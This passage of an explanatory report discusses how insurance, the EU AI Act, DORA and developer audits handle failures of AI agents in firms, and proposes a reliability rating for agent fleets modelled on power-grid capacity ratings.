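Insurance can solve part of this problem because the insurer has more money than the firm. If the premium falls when checking improves, insurance also gives the firm a reason to check. The same paper predicts that companies will compete by guaranteeing the results of AI work, which it calls "Liability-as-a-Service".

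In 2025 a Canadian company, Armilla, launched an insurance policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI system performs below an initially assessed level. The policy would not pay out for a system that was poor from the start and got no worse. Other insurers have been trying to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A firm's general liability policy may therefore no longer cover an agent's mistakes.

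This reluctance is understandable because AI failures can share a common cause. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an agent's error. If the errors are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, and the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2%, so reserves of $20 million are nearly always enough. If all the firms run the same model and fail together, the average loss is still $10 million a year, but it comes entirely from a 1% chance of losing $1 billion.

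An insurer can reduce this danger by limiting how many of its customers depend on any one model, if customers disclose which models they use. It can also cap its payments, but then the firms or the people they harm bear the largest losses.

### Required oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used in hiring and credit decisions. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design should also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

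The Act as passed in 2024 set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to no later than 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The law makes firms spend money on oversight, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The human testers in Anthropic's experiment could refuse any dangerous command but rarely did. A firm with similar overseers could miss most errors even with trained staff, a working stop button and a complete record of approvals. Regulators could test for this by planting known errors in the work. Most office agents, including many that answer customers or process invoices, also fall outside the high-risk category.

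### Continuity duties for banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Firms must have plans for keeping critical services running when technology fails, and must test those plans at least once a year. They must also have a way to leave any outside supplier that supports a critical service, and keep a register of their technology contracts.

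DORA thus makes the bank pay for part of its fallback, even if its managers would have risked having none. It does not prescribe how many people a bank must keep ready to replace its agents. A bank might plan to switch to a second AI vendor that turns out to use the same model, or test its plan on a quiet afternoon. A more demanding test would be to turn the agents off during a busy period and measure how much work was late.

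The registers could show when many banks rely on the same backup provider, which no single bank can see. The law lets EU supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers that much of the financial system depends on, and oversee those suppliers directly.

### Audits of developers

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to get independent annual audits, starting in 2028. These audits can show whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, but not how dependable the model is in a particular firm, because they don't examine that firm's checks or fallback staff.

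Suppose two firms use the same audited model, which gets 5% of their tasks wrong. One has reviewers who catch 80% of the errors, and the other accepts everything, so one error per 100 tasks gets through at the first firm and five at the second. The first firm might also have staff trained to take over if the model goes offline, while the second might have none. The developer's audit would not reflect either difference.

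### What a rating for agents would require

An independent rating of how many staff a fleet of agents can free up could help buyers negotiate better contracts and insurers set better premiums. The rating would be the agents' capacity credit for a stated kind of work and service standard.

The first is a common record of failures. Vendors and users would all have to report the same information, including the number of tasks attempted, the time of each outage, the model version, and the errors found in random samples. The task count is needed because a busy vendor would otherwise look worse than a small one. Random samples would catch errors that nobody had noticed, so a vendor couldn't look best just because its errors went unreported.

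Pooling the records would help more with measuring errors in the agents' work than with measuring provider outages. If 100 firms each check 300 results, together they have 30,000 examples of the agents' work. But if they all use one provider for a month, they have seen only one month of its outages. Individual performance can also vary quickly. The power company Vistra told FERC that some plants did well on one day of Winter Storm Elliott and badly on the next.

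The rater would also need to test agents under peak load, because agents that work well at night may slow down or fail when every customer is using the same provider at once. The test should include the people who check the agents' work. PJM tightened its testing requirements as part of the 2024 changes.

Finally, vendors would have to disclose who provides their model, cloud service and any backup. An office that splits its work between two vendors can release fewer people if both depend on the same provider, and rating each vendor separately would not show that shared dependence.

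Raters would also have to choose whether to rate a model or each installation of it. PJM gives every technology a class rating and adjusts it for individual plants. Monitoring Analytics' *Executive Summary for the IMM Proposal* (2025) calls for all the calculations to be specific to each plant. For agents, a rating of the model could be an easy starting point, but each firm would have to adjust it for its own tasks, reviewers and fallback staff.

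### Objections to a rating

At the prices used earlier, testing every three months would cost $60,000 a year, which could be a lot for a small firm. If 100 similar firms shared the tests, each would pay $600 a year, though the results would fit each firm less well. *The hidden cost of AI is now governance* (Slater-Robins, 2026) cites an analyst at the research firm ISG, who says that many companies have spent most on adding controls to AI systems already in use. A firm that records failures from the start would probably pay less.

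Vendors would also try to improve their ratings without improving their service. They could train agents on the test cases, steer difficult customers elsewhere or report only the failures that customers had noticed. Unannounced tests and samples taken by outsiders would make this harder. Self-reported capacity can be badly wrong even without cheating. On the second day of Winter Storm Elliott, companies that pay customers to cut their power use told the grid operator PJM they could reduce demand by 7,400 MW, but delivered 2,400 MW.

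Changing the rating formula can change the apparent supply. When PJM raised its rating for these demand cuts, the amount it bought rose from 5,531 MW to 7,299 MW, although the capacity on offer had hardly changed, according to PJM (2025). The new rating may well be more accurate, but suppliers have reason to lobby over the method because so much money can depend on it.

The hardest problem is that a rating can go out of date when a model changes, and an AI vendor may replace its model several times a year. Power planners face a slower version of this problem. Monitoring Analytics proposed removing both Winter Storm Elliott and the 2014 cold spell from the data behind PJM's ratings for 2027/28. Old storms may be a poor guide to how plants that have since improved will perform, but removing them leaves the data with fewer of the rare events that matter most.

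A rater could let the accuracy part of a rating expire with each new model version. A provider's outage record, the speed of the fallback staff and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch should stay useful for longer, though a new model may make errors that are harder to spot.

A buyer could also rely less on forecasts. PJM's market monitor has proposed paying plants for their actual performance in each hour instead of using class ratings drawn from a few bad hours. A firm could similarly pay its vendor $1 per task on an ordinary day and $5 on its busiest days, when a failure costs more. This would reward the vendor for being available on those days, whatever model it uses. But the firm would still need to estimate the agents' capacity credit before deciding how many people to let go.
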